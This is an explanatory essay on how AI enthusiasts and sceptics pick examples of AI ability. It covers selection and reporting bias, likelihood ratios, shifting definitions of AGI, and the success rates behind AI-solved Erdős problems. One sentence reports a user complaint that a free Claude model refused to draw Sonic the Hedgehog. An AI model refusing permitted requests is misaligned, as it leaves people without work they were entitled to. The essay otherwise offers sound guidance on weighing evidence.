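# How enthusiasts and sceptics choose their examples of what AI can do, and how to judge them

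## Who the two sides are and what they disagree about

Researchers, journalists and company executives have argued for years over how capable artificial intelligence is and how large its effects will be. The argument now centres on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, and recent versions also write software, search the web and prove theorems. Enthusiasts argue that AI is already very capable, improving fast, or both. Sceptics argue that people overstate its abilities, its usefulness or how fast it is improving, though they differ on which. Both sides consider themselves realists and argue mostly from examples.

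### Two attempts to draw the line

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted critics of AI into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay for his newsletter, Platformer. One camp believed that AI "is fake and sucks", while the other, which included Newton, believed that it is "real and dangerous". As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the following year, and ten things AI had done in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. He kept a file of such stories, which grew by one or two a week. He wrote that the dismissive camp fixated on failures, such as chatbots miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and took oddly little interest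 in successes.

Newton associated that camp with Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, calling the division a false dichotomy. He argued that AI is real, that large language models are "wildly overrated", and that they are already dangerous because a system that can't tell what is true can still produce propaganda. He expected artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people across the whole range of intellectual work) to arrive, but not soon. He also criticised the list for mixing language models with special-purpose systems that may work quite differently, and for leaving out scams, misinformation and denied insurance claims.

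The media scholar Dave Karpf admitted that his social media posts contain some version of "AI is fake and it sucks". But in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he said the serious objection is that a technology can do harm because important institutions adopt it before anyone has fixed its flaws. His example was ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire for the police. Press coverage in 2012 raised worries about surveillance on the assumption that the product worked, but a 2024 audit found that it wasted New York officers' time.

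Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, described eight groups of sceptics in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024). They ranged from cognitive scientists to critics of AI art, and he gave Marcus a place of his own because he fitted several groups. On whether each group thought AI was fake or that it sucked, Riley answered "no" for seven and "kind of" for one, a "neo-Luddite wing" that included the journalist Ed Zitron. Riley tentatively listed the programmer Simon Willison as a technical sceptic. Willison (2024) thought the label sounded right because the group's interests included both how the models work and where they fail.

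So Newton's division described few actual people, but it did describe a habit among sceptics. Karpf conceded that they had moved from saying that AI could not handle images to saying that it could not handle video, without admitting how fast AI had improved.

Two years later the philosopher Dan Williams drew the line somewhere else. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, set out a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims:

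- Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will speed up progress dramatically. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement.
- The process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps by packing a century of technological progress into a decade.

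Williams contrasted this with "responsible AI scepticism", the position he leans towards himself. Its holders accept that AI is improving rapidly and do not dismiss the models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that string together probable words without understanding them. But they expect slower self-improvement, patchier superintelligence and more gradual social change than the enthusiasts do. Williams found none of their arguments decisive, and he noted that the critics' forecasts had often been less accurate than the enthusiasts', as in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

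Newton described sceptics as denying that AI works, while both of the positions Williams describes accept that it does. But Williams's label "responsible" scepticism excludes by definition critics who still hold that language models understand nothing, however good their reasons are.

### Four questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four separate questions as one: what AI can do at all, how reliably it can do it, how useful that is in practice, and how fast things are changing. Most of the people above are enthusiasts on some of these questions and sceptics on others.

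Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 illustrate several of these positions. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its Claude models to prove this 1859 conjecture about the behaviour of the prime numbers, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the sceptics' own phrase ironically in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026), which reported a proof of 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing", but argued that current AI could not have done it without a brilliant mathematician steering it for months, and that the 250,000-page proof had so far taught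 nobody any general lesson about mathematics.

Marcus and Aaronson mostly agreed about what AI can do with expert help. Marcus's doubts were about what it can do alone and what the result is good for. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede questioned the result's value more strongly in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof ought to give people insight and that this one gives none. A reader can fully accept their argument without thinking the models any less capable.

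Reliability is a separate question, because one proof, however hard, doesn't show how often a model succeeds. In 2024 Marcus called language models powerful but "unreliable and untrustworthy". Newton granted in his Platformer essay that nobody could guarantee any single answer from a chatbot. But he argued that the answers had become much more honest and helpful in two years, that Google does not guarantee its search results either, and that most users adjust. The two men agreed that the models made errors but disagreed about how much the errors mattered. That depends a good deal on the use, since an error in aiming a weapon is more serious than one in drafting an email.

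AI can also be reliable on some tasks and surprisingly unreliable on others that people find similar or easier. Many writers call this unevenness jaggedness. In 2024, language models could write poems that participants in a blind test preferred to human ones, but could still miscount the letters in "strawberry".

A newer form of the unevenness appears in agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent asked to plan a trip, for example, searches for flights and hotels, checks them against the budget and dates, and puts together an itinerary. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the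 results. Training explains part of the gap. Developers can let a model practise on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as writing software that must pass tests, but no comparably simple check exists for a good research idea.

Roberto Pieraccini is both an enthusiast and a sceptic. He spent decades on speech technology and remembers making promises about it that took nearly thirty more years to come true. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) counts language models among the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, but he thinks the industry oversells teams of agents. In his own travel-planning experiments, a single agent did as well as several cooperating ones when both had the same computing power. He has not yet published the details, and the finding covers one kind of task, so it is better evidence of his position than of a general rule.

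### AI as a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write mainly about the gap between what AI can do and how useful it becomes. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. It distinguishes three stages: inventing AI methods such as language models, building products on those methods, and getting people and firms to adopt the products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods does not immediately lead to wide adoption. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

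In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to pass clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, described the core of their thesis as a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society, in which benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it. The thesis does not depend on models being weak, and they warned that readers who had come round to it out of disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's new model that summer, had perhaps not understood it.

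By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They drew a chart with one axis for taking AI's transformative potential seriously and another for taking the bottlenecks seriously, and placed themselves high on both. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the frame correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement.

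The label "normal technology" has critics on both sides. The education writer Audrey Watters, whom Riley had listed among the sceptics, rejected it outright in a talk published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). On the other side, the pseudonymous blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a human can, including managing other AIs. If it does, theahura argues, no jobs will remain for people. The central disagreement is whether a sufficiently capable AI could remove the bottlenecks itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of these bottlenecks, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Even so, they have written a joint statement with authors who expect superintelligence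 soon.

"AI is moving fast" can be a claim about the models or about the world. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the enthusiasts on the models but firmly sceptical about the world. In 2024 Marcus was sceptical about the models too, and said he would bet a lot that making them larger was bringing diminishing returns. But he would not bet the entire species on it, and he thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason for governments to prepare at once. On policy, that put him closer to Newton than a reader would guess from their headlines.

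### Why each side finds the examples it needs

People who disagree about AI are often drawing on genuine experience of different products, used for different jobs. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and its paying subscribers at more than 50 million, about one in eighteen. Even fewer people run coding agents, and American adults most often use chatbots for basic information searches. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, complained in a post quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) that many people form their opinion of AI from one session with the free version of ChatGPT. He reported spending 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents.

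Heavy users of AI don't necessarily see it more clearly than other people do. Anthropic found in March 2026 that experienced users of Claude attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. Practice may have improved their results, but Axios' *America's next class war* (2026) reported that the company's researchers allowed for another explanation, that sophisticated people may have signed up first. That would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we see are not a random draw from all cases.

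Reporting bias is a selection effect that occurs when people publish or share one kind of result more often than another. Newton's file of successes is a small example. The website The AI Downside collects failures instead. Its *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026) gathered a week of complaints from the forum Hacker News, including one from a user whose free version of Claude had refused to draw Sonic the Hedgehog. Even if every item in both collections were true, a reader could not tell from either one how often AI succeeds or fails.

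Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept whatever fits an existing belief, then affects readers as well as the people who collect the examples. The neurologist Steven Novella's *The AI Conundrum* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to this bias, because anyone with a story about AI can easily find support for it. Commentators have a further reason to keep to their positions, since a newsletter's subscribers tend to come for a familiar view. Nobody in these exchanges has measured how strong that incentive is. Marcus denied that scepticism was a comfortable occupation, citing ridicule from heads of AI companies and hate mail from their followers.

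AI companies have the strongest financial motive. They need customers and investors, and they choose what to show them. When OpenAI launched a $200-a-month subscription in December 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three researchers presented bar charts of the new model beating its predecessors on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One might consist of two hundred programming exercises, with a point for each program that passes its tests. Forecasts can also help attract customers and investors. Karpf called Altman's promise that AI would "solve all of physics" a load-bearing prediction, one that brings in funds which nobody has to return if it fails. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a policy brief for public bodies, warned that when companies make claims about present products, they are often describing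 future ones. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

Ball's rule is too blunt. Williams pointed out that many people who believe superintelligence is imminent do not work for AI companies, and that the believers who work for them have built something that works. A company's stake in the outcome is a good reason to ask which cases it left out, but it does not prove that the published ones are false. For example, the Riemann proof came from an Anthropic employee, and the Lean community confirmed it independently.

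That proof also answers one suspicion about how examples are selected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argued that after earlier successes it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Riemann hypothesis was harder to explain away because people had named it as the result to watch for decades before any machine came near proving it.

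## Stating the claim so that an example can count for or against it

The Riemann proof refuted the claim that AI could not help prove a famous theorem, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI saves an accountant time. How much an example counts depends on the exact claim, which people arguing about AI often leave vague.

### Five kinds of claim

Each of the four earlier questions has a matching kind of claim: existence (AI has done something at least once), rate (how often it does it), usefulness and trend. A fifth kind, typical use, is about what ordinary users get. The table applies all five to an invented example, an AI system that looks for errors in contracts.

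| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The system has found a serious error that lawyers missed. | One confirmed case, with a record of the help it had |
| Rate | The system finds 90% of serious errors. | Results for every contract in a sample that someone fixed in advance |
| Typical use | Lawyers who use the system usually get a correct review. | A random sample of real requests and answers, from the versions people actually use |
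| Trend | The system finds more errors than it did a year ago. | The same test with the same scoring, at two or more dates |
| Usefulness | Law firms review contracts faster with the system. | A comparison of work with and without it, including time spent checking its answers |

A measured success rate may differ from what people get in typical use. Researchers often test the best available model with careful instructions and clean documents, while an ordinary user may have the free version and a badly scanned contract. A high rate also doesn't guarantee that the system is useful. If the system finds 95% of errors but nobody knows which ones it missed, a cautious lawyer will still read every page.

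### What a single case can prove

One confirmed success refutes the claim that AI cannot do something, but one confirmed failure refutes only the claim that AI always succeeds at it, a claim few people make. Neither example gives the success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, including unreported ones.

"AI can do legal research" may mean that AI has done it at least once, or that a lawyer can rely on AI to do it. An enthusiast who means the first offers a good memo that AI wrote, and a sceptic who means the second answers with a court case that AI made up. Both incidents may have happened, but they are evidence about different claims.

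Novella wrote in *The AI Conundrum* that working applications, such as better control of robotic limbs, had more or less disproved the view that AI is all hype, but that other proposed applications might still be mostly hype. One good application is enough to refute the first claim, but testing the second requires counting how many of the proposed applications work.

A single failure matters more when the claim is sweeping. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the "AGI era" had begun with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). If AGI means matching people at every cognitive task, one such thing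 would refute the claim, though we would learn very little from it about how useful Astra is.

### How much a chosen example is worth

Somebody has usually chosen the example, and a reader can allow for the choosing by estimating a ratio:

chance of being shown the example if the claim is true ÷ chance of being shown it if the claim is false

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the example is not evidence either way. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by ten, so a reader who thought the claim was 50% likely should now think it is about 91% likely.

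Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations. A sceptic believes it makes a serious error in 1% of them, or 10,000, while an enthusiast believes the rate is 0.1%, or 1,000. Then a screenshot of one error appears online. If users post one error in every hundred, the sceptic should expect about 100 screenshots and the enthusiast about ten. At least one screenshot is practically certain under either belief, so the ratio of the two probabilities is almost exactly 1.

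If users post only one error in a thousand, the expected number of screenshots falls to ten if the sceptic is right and one if the enthusiast is right. The chance of seeing at least one screenshot is more than 99.9% in the first case and about 63% in the second, a ratio of 1.6. Seeing at least one would therefore raise an undecided reader's confidence in the sceptic's claim from 50% to 61%. Counting the screenshots helps only if someone knows how often users post errors, because a hundred screenshots could come from 10,000 errors if users posted 1% of them, or from 1,000 if they posted 10%.

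The same error would be much better evidence if it turned up in a conversation picked at random, because it would then be ten times as likely on the sceptic's figure (1%) as on the enthusiast's (0.1%). A random sample of 1,000 conversations would come close to settling the dispute. The sceptic would expect about ten errors in it and the enthusiast about one. The chance of finding no errors would be 37% if the enthusiast's figure is right and 0.004% if the sceptic's is.

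The blogger Scott Alexander discussed a similar mistake in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. China has more than a billion people, so if even one in a thousand were a robber, a bigot could cite a million true cases in support of a false stereotype. Alexander wrote that such a person could recite crimes for months and "still have absolutely no point" (quoted in Econlib, 2015). Alyssa Vance, who named this the "Chinese robber fallacy", defined it as blaming one group for a problem that other groups have just as much. The fair comparison for a chatbot's error rate is the error rate of whatever the user would otherwise have relied on, such as a search engine or a colleague.

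The ratio works the same way for successes. If a company tries its model on hundreds of open mathematical problems, such as those Paul Erdős left, and announces only the ones it solves, a fairly weak model may be as sure to produce an announcement as a strong one. This selection does no harm when the example supports an existence claim, because a correct proof by an AI system could not appear if no AI system were able to produce one. The ratio is then enormous, however many failures the company did not report.

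### Naming the system, the version and the date

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side is talking about bicycles and the other about trucks. When rockets get faster, customers ring their car dealers to ask when they can buy the faster models. "AI" is a similarly broad word, covering both ChatGPT and the software that banks use to assess loan applicants.

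The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, added that almost any statement about "vehicles" is true of only a small fraction of them. *AI Snake Oil* describes an 85-year-old American whose insurance payments stopped because software had predicted that she would be ready to leave care in 17 days. She was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. Her case is evidence about software that predicts people's futures, but it has little bearing on whether a chatbot can write a program.

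A product's name is not precise enough either. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, pointed out that companies change models without changing their names, and have not always announced the changes. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

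Settings matter because the company behind a chatbot may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model. An agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model could therefore get a sum wrong in one app and right in another that gives it a calculator.

Michaelov and colleagues concluded that a closed model, which people can use only through the company's own service, is good enough for an existence proof. Measuring how well it performs would require a stable version that researchers can return to, and they knew of no company that guaranteed one. Giving the approximate version and the date at least helps readers see when a result may no longer hold. A usable claim about a success rate might read, "In November 2026 this version, with web search on and one attempt per question, answered 87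 of 100 tax questions correctly."

Such details are easily lost when someone retells the result, and AI can make this worse. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures apply to the models tested at the time, and current models may do better or worse.

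### Chess and the AI effect

Even a precise claim is of little use if people change what counts as success. The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

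Others in the report disagreed about what the game had shown. The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial, since the players have perfect information, and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who had predicted that a computer would become champion far sooner than one did, was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking. The forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what the next "arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go.

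A program called AlphaGo beat top professional Go players between 2015 and 2017. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, but the result barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

But Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that Deep Blue could not explain what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Experts had treated chess as a proxy for general intelligence because people who played it well could also do many other things, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it well and do nothing else.

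After Deep Blue won a rematch the next year, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed with this objection that the program was too narrow to count as intelligent. But he rejected a worse one, that it was merely searching "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that human chess also depends on neurons that don't understand the game.

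### How companies loosened "AGI"

Companies have tended to move standards the other way. In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines to keep them apart, and that the leading labs now try to erase it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition soon mattered financially, because Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how this arrangement changed. Under a 2023 agreement, whose terms leaked the following year, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. From October 2025,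 an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration that AGI had been achieved. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause no longer applied.

About four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the remark as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

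Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argued that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of those who claim to be building it. The $100 billion clause supports their argument, although it was not obviously a looser standard than the charter's. Anyone can check a profit figure, but it measures business success rather than ability. Brockman's "era" is much looser because he named no result that would show he was wrong.

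Some people who say that AGI has arrived have not changed their standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general even though they were weak. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that AGI was here.

### Telling a fair revision from an excuse

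Revising a standard is legitimate when a system passes the test without having the ability the test was supposed to indicate. Whoever revises it should be able to name something specific that the system still cannot do, as Davis did with checkmate. "It is only calculating" fails this requirement because a critic could say it of any computer, whatever it did.

It also matters whether people admit that the old test went against them, and whether they name the new test before they know its result. Hofstadter openly gave up his view of chess and said he still thought machines could not create music or literature of real artistic quality. The sceptics Karpf described moved on from images to video without openly conceding anything.

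The likelihood ratio is also a check on consistency. Suppose an intelligent machine would pass some test 90% of the time and an unintelligent one 30% of the time. A pass then favours intelligence by three to one, and a failure counts against it by seven to one. Someone who decides after a pass that the test means nothing is implying that both kinds of machine were equally likely to pass. They were then equally likely to fail, so earlier failures weren't evidence either. A sceptic may fairly dismiss Deep Blue's victory because a narrow program could win at chess, but can't then consistently cite decades of bad chess programs as evidence that machines can't think.

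Enthusiasts who announce AGI should likewise say which definition they are using and which result satisfies it. Brockman pointed to Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with people. The foundation that runs the benchmark said Astra had made meaningful progress towards generalisation, but added that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that people should stop using the term AGI. The differences between its definitions hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any of them, but AI's abilities are uneven, so it can now meet some definitions while falling well short of others. Toner recommended naming specific milestones instead, such as AI that does all the work of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AGI is not a milestone*,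 an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued that when a company declares it has built AGI, by any definition, businesses and policymakers have no reason to do anything differently.

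## Judging a publicised success: how many attempts lie behind it

A solved mathematical problem avoids most arguments about definitions, because a proof is either correct or it isn't. But readers can't learn from a correct proof how many other problems the system failed to solve, or whether anyone had tried hard to solve this one before. Paul Erdős's problems illustrate this best, because people have documented the false claims and failures as well as the successes.

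Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions and offered between $10 and several thousand dollars for answers to some. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one "open" or "solved". By August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Some of the problems are central questions in their field, while others are passing remarks that hardly anyone followed up.

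### Ten problems that people had already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the post soon disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

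The misunderstanding was about the word "open". On Bloom's site it meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper with the solution. At the end of that month, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems were labelled open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke took the word to mean roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. Such searches are hard because the solutions are scattered across decades of journals. One solution they describe was in a 1976 paper unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

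Weil's examples were therefore good evidence that GPT-5 could search mathematical literature, which Bloom himself found "useful and impressive enough". They didn't show whether it could solve an open problem. A newer model solved one within three months.

### From problem 333 to problem 728

In December 2025 two friends, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers, and wrote that they believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that this was the second time this had happened to him, and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

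By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The problem is to find how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where n! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. The proof shows that, even with a and b both well below n, the excess can be about as large as any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, for infinitely many values of n. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to turn the argument into a Lean proof that a computer could check. Sothanaphan (2026) wrote up the proof for human readers in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* and called 728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system acting autonomously.

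Even this success was smaller than it sounds. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, agreed that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", but pointed out that Erdős had misstated it. Members of Bloom's site had worked out the intended version only a few months before, which helps explain why nobody had published an answer. The AI's strategy also resembled earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Sothanaphan recorded that, after the proof appeared, Pomerance reached similar results by extending his own older methods.

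Later that month Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A member of the site then noticed that an obscure theorem immediately reduced the problem to a result from 1936. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was still correct and took a different approach, but anyone who knew both results could have solved the problem decades earlier.

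### How many attempts it takes to make a headline

Tao (2026) warned on 17 January that reporting bias makes it very hard to judge the true success rate of AI tools. People and companies have little reason to disclose that their tool made no progress on an open problem, and reports of failure are less likely to spread on social media than reports of success. He recommended a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording both successes and failures. Tao put the success rate on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes overwhelmingly among the easier problems.

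Even a record like this needs careful reading. On the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model's output contained a claimed solution. Reviewers then add labels such as "incorrect", "known" for a result people already had, and "technicality" for an answer that fits the problem's wording but misses its point. Only "accepted" means that someone has verified the answer.

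A success rate of 1% or 2% sounds too low to produce a steady supply of news, but a little arithmetic shows why it does. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and someone makes N independent attempts:

expected number of successes = pN

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second formula works because each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. With a success rate of 1.5% and 600 open problems, we should expect nine successes, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 8,700.

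The table compares this system with a much weaker one that succeeds only once in 500 attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at a 0.2% rate | Chance of at least one success at a 1.5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2% | 14% |
| 100 | 18% | 78% |
| 600 | 70% | 99.99% |

The better system is 7.5 times as likely to succeed if each makes one attempt, but only 1.4 times as likely to produce at least one success if each makes 600. Readers can therefore learn little about how good a system is from the announcement of a single solution unless the company also says how many problems it tried.

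The formulas treat every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which is not quite true. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra several attempts at many difficult Erdős problems. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problems 548 and 571 in only one attempt out of three. It solved none of another 56 problems in 172 attempts. An average success rate of a few per cent can therefore combine a few problems that a model solves nearly every time with many that it never solves.

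When someone runs a model repeatedly on the same problem, the number of successes depends on whether the model can solve that problem. A hundred attempts at problem 74 would produce about a hundred solutions, and a hundred attempts at a problem beyond the model's ability would produce none. For a sweep of many different problems, the expected number of successes is still pN, as long as p is the average success rate across them.

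### Nine out of 353

Google DeepMind has published the number of problems it tried as well as the number it solved. In January 2026 a team led by the company reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. An AI system proposed answers, and an AI check narrowed them down before human experts reviewed them. The team reported 13 results, but Quanta Magazine notes that nine of these were old, forgotten solutions. The other four are about 0.6% of the 700 problems.

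*From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include the solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently established that all 700 problems were open. The AI screening could also have discarded correct proofs before any expert saw them, so the model may have got more right than the four that the whole process found.

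The company's second attempt used Lean to check the answers. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a proof, Lean checks each step, and the model uses the error messages to try again. The most elaborate version also ranked its unfinished proofs and built on the more promising ones. The researchers ran it on all 353 Erdős statements that people had by then translated into Lean, with a limit of 3,000 rounds per search, and it solved nine.

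Nine out of 353 is 2.5%, but with so few successes, chance could easily have made the figure somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 4.8%, which is the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The interval allows only for chance, not for how the problems were selected. The 353 statements probably weren't typical of open problems, since volunteers had chosen which problems to translate.

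Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine successes are statements from seven problems, because Lean's collection lists parts and variants separately. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For problem 138, for example, the system proved only a variant, and the main problem remains open. A strict count would therefore lower the number of successes, but also the number of attempts, since some of the 353 statements also belong to the same problem.

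The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a much higher rate of 9%. The researchers had asked Gemini, Google's language model, to choose 500 conjectures from 2,649. *OEIS Open* (2026) quotes their instructions to pick problems that were mathematically interesting and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". The 9% is a fair result for conjectures chosen that way, but not a reliable estimate for all 2,649.

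### What "a few hundred dollars per problem" meant

The DeepMind paper's summary gives a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars", and The Decoder repeated the figure in the headline of *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The figure is neither what the company spent on each of the 353 problems nor its whole bill divided by nine, though a reader might assume either.

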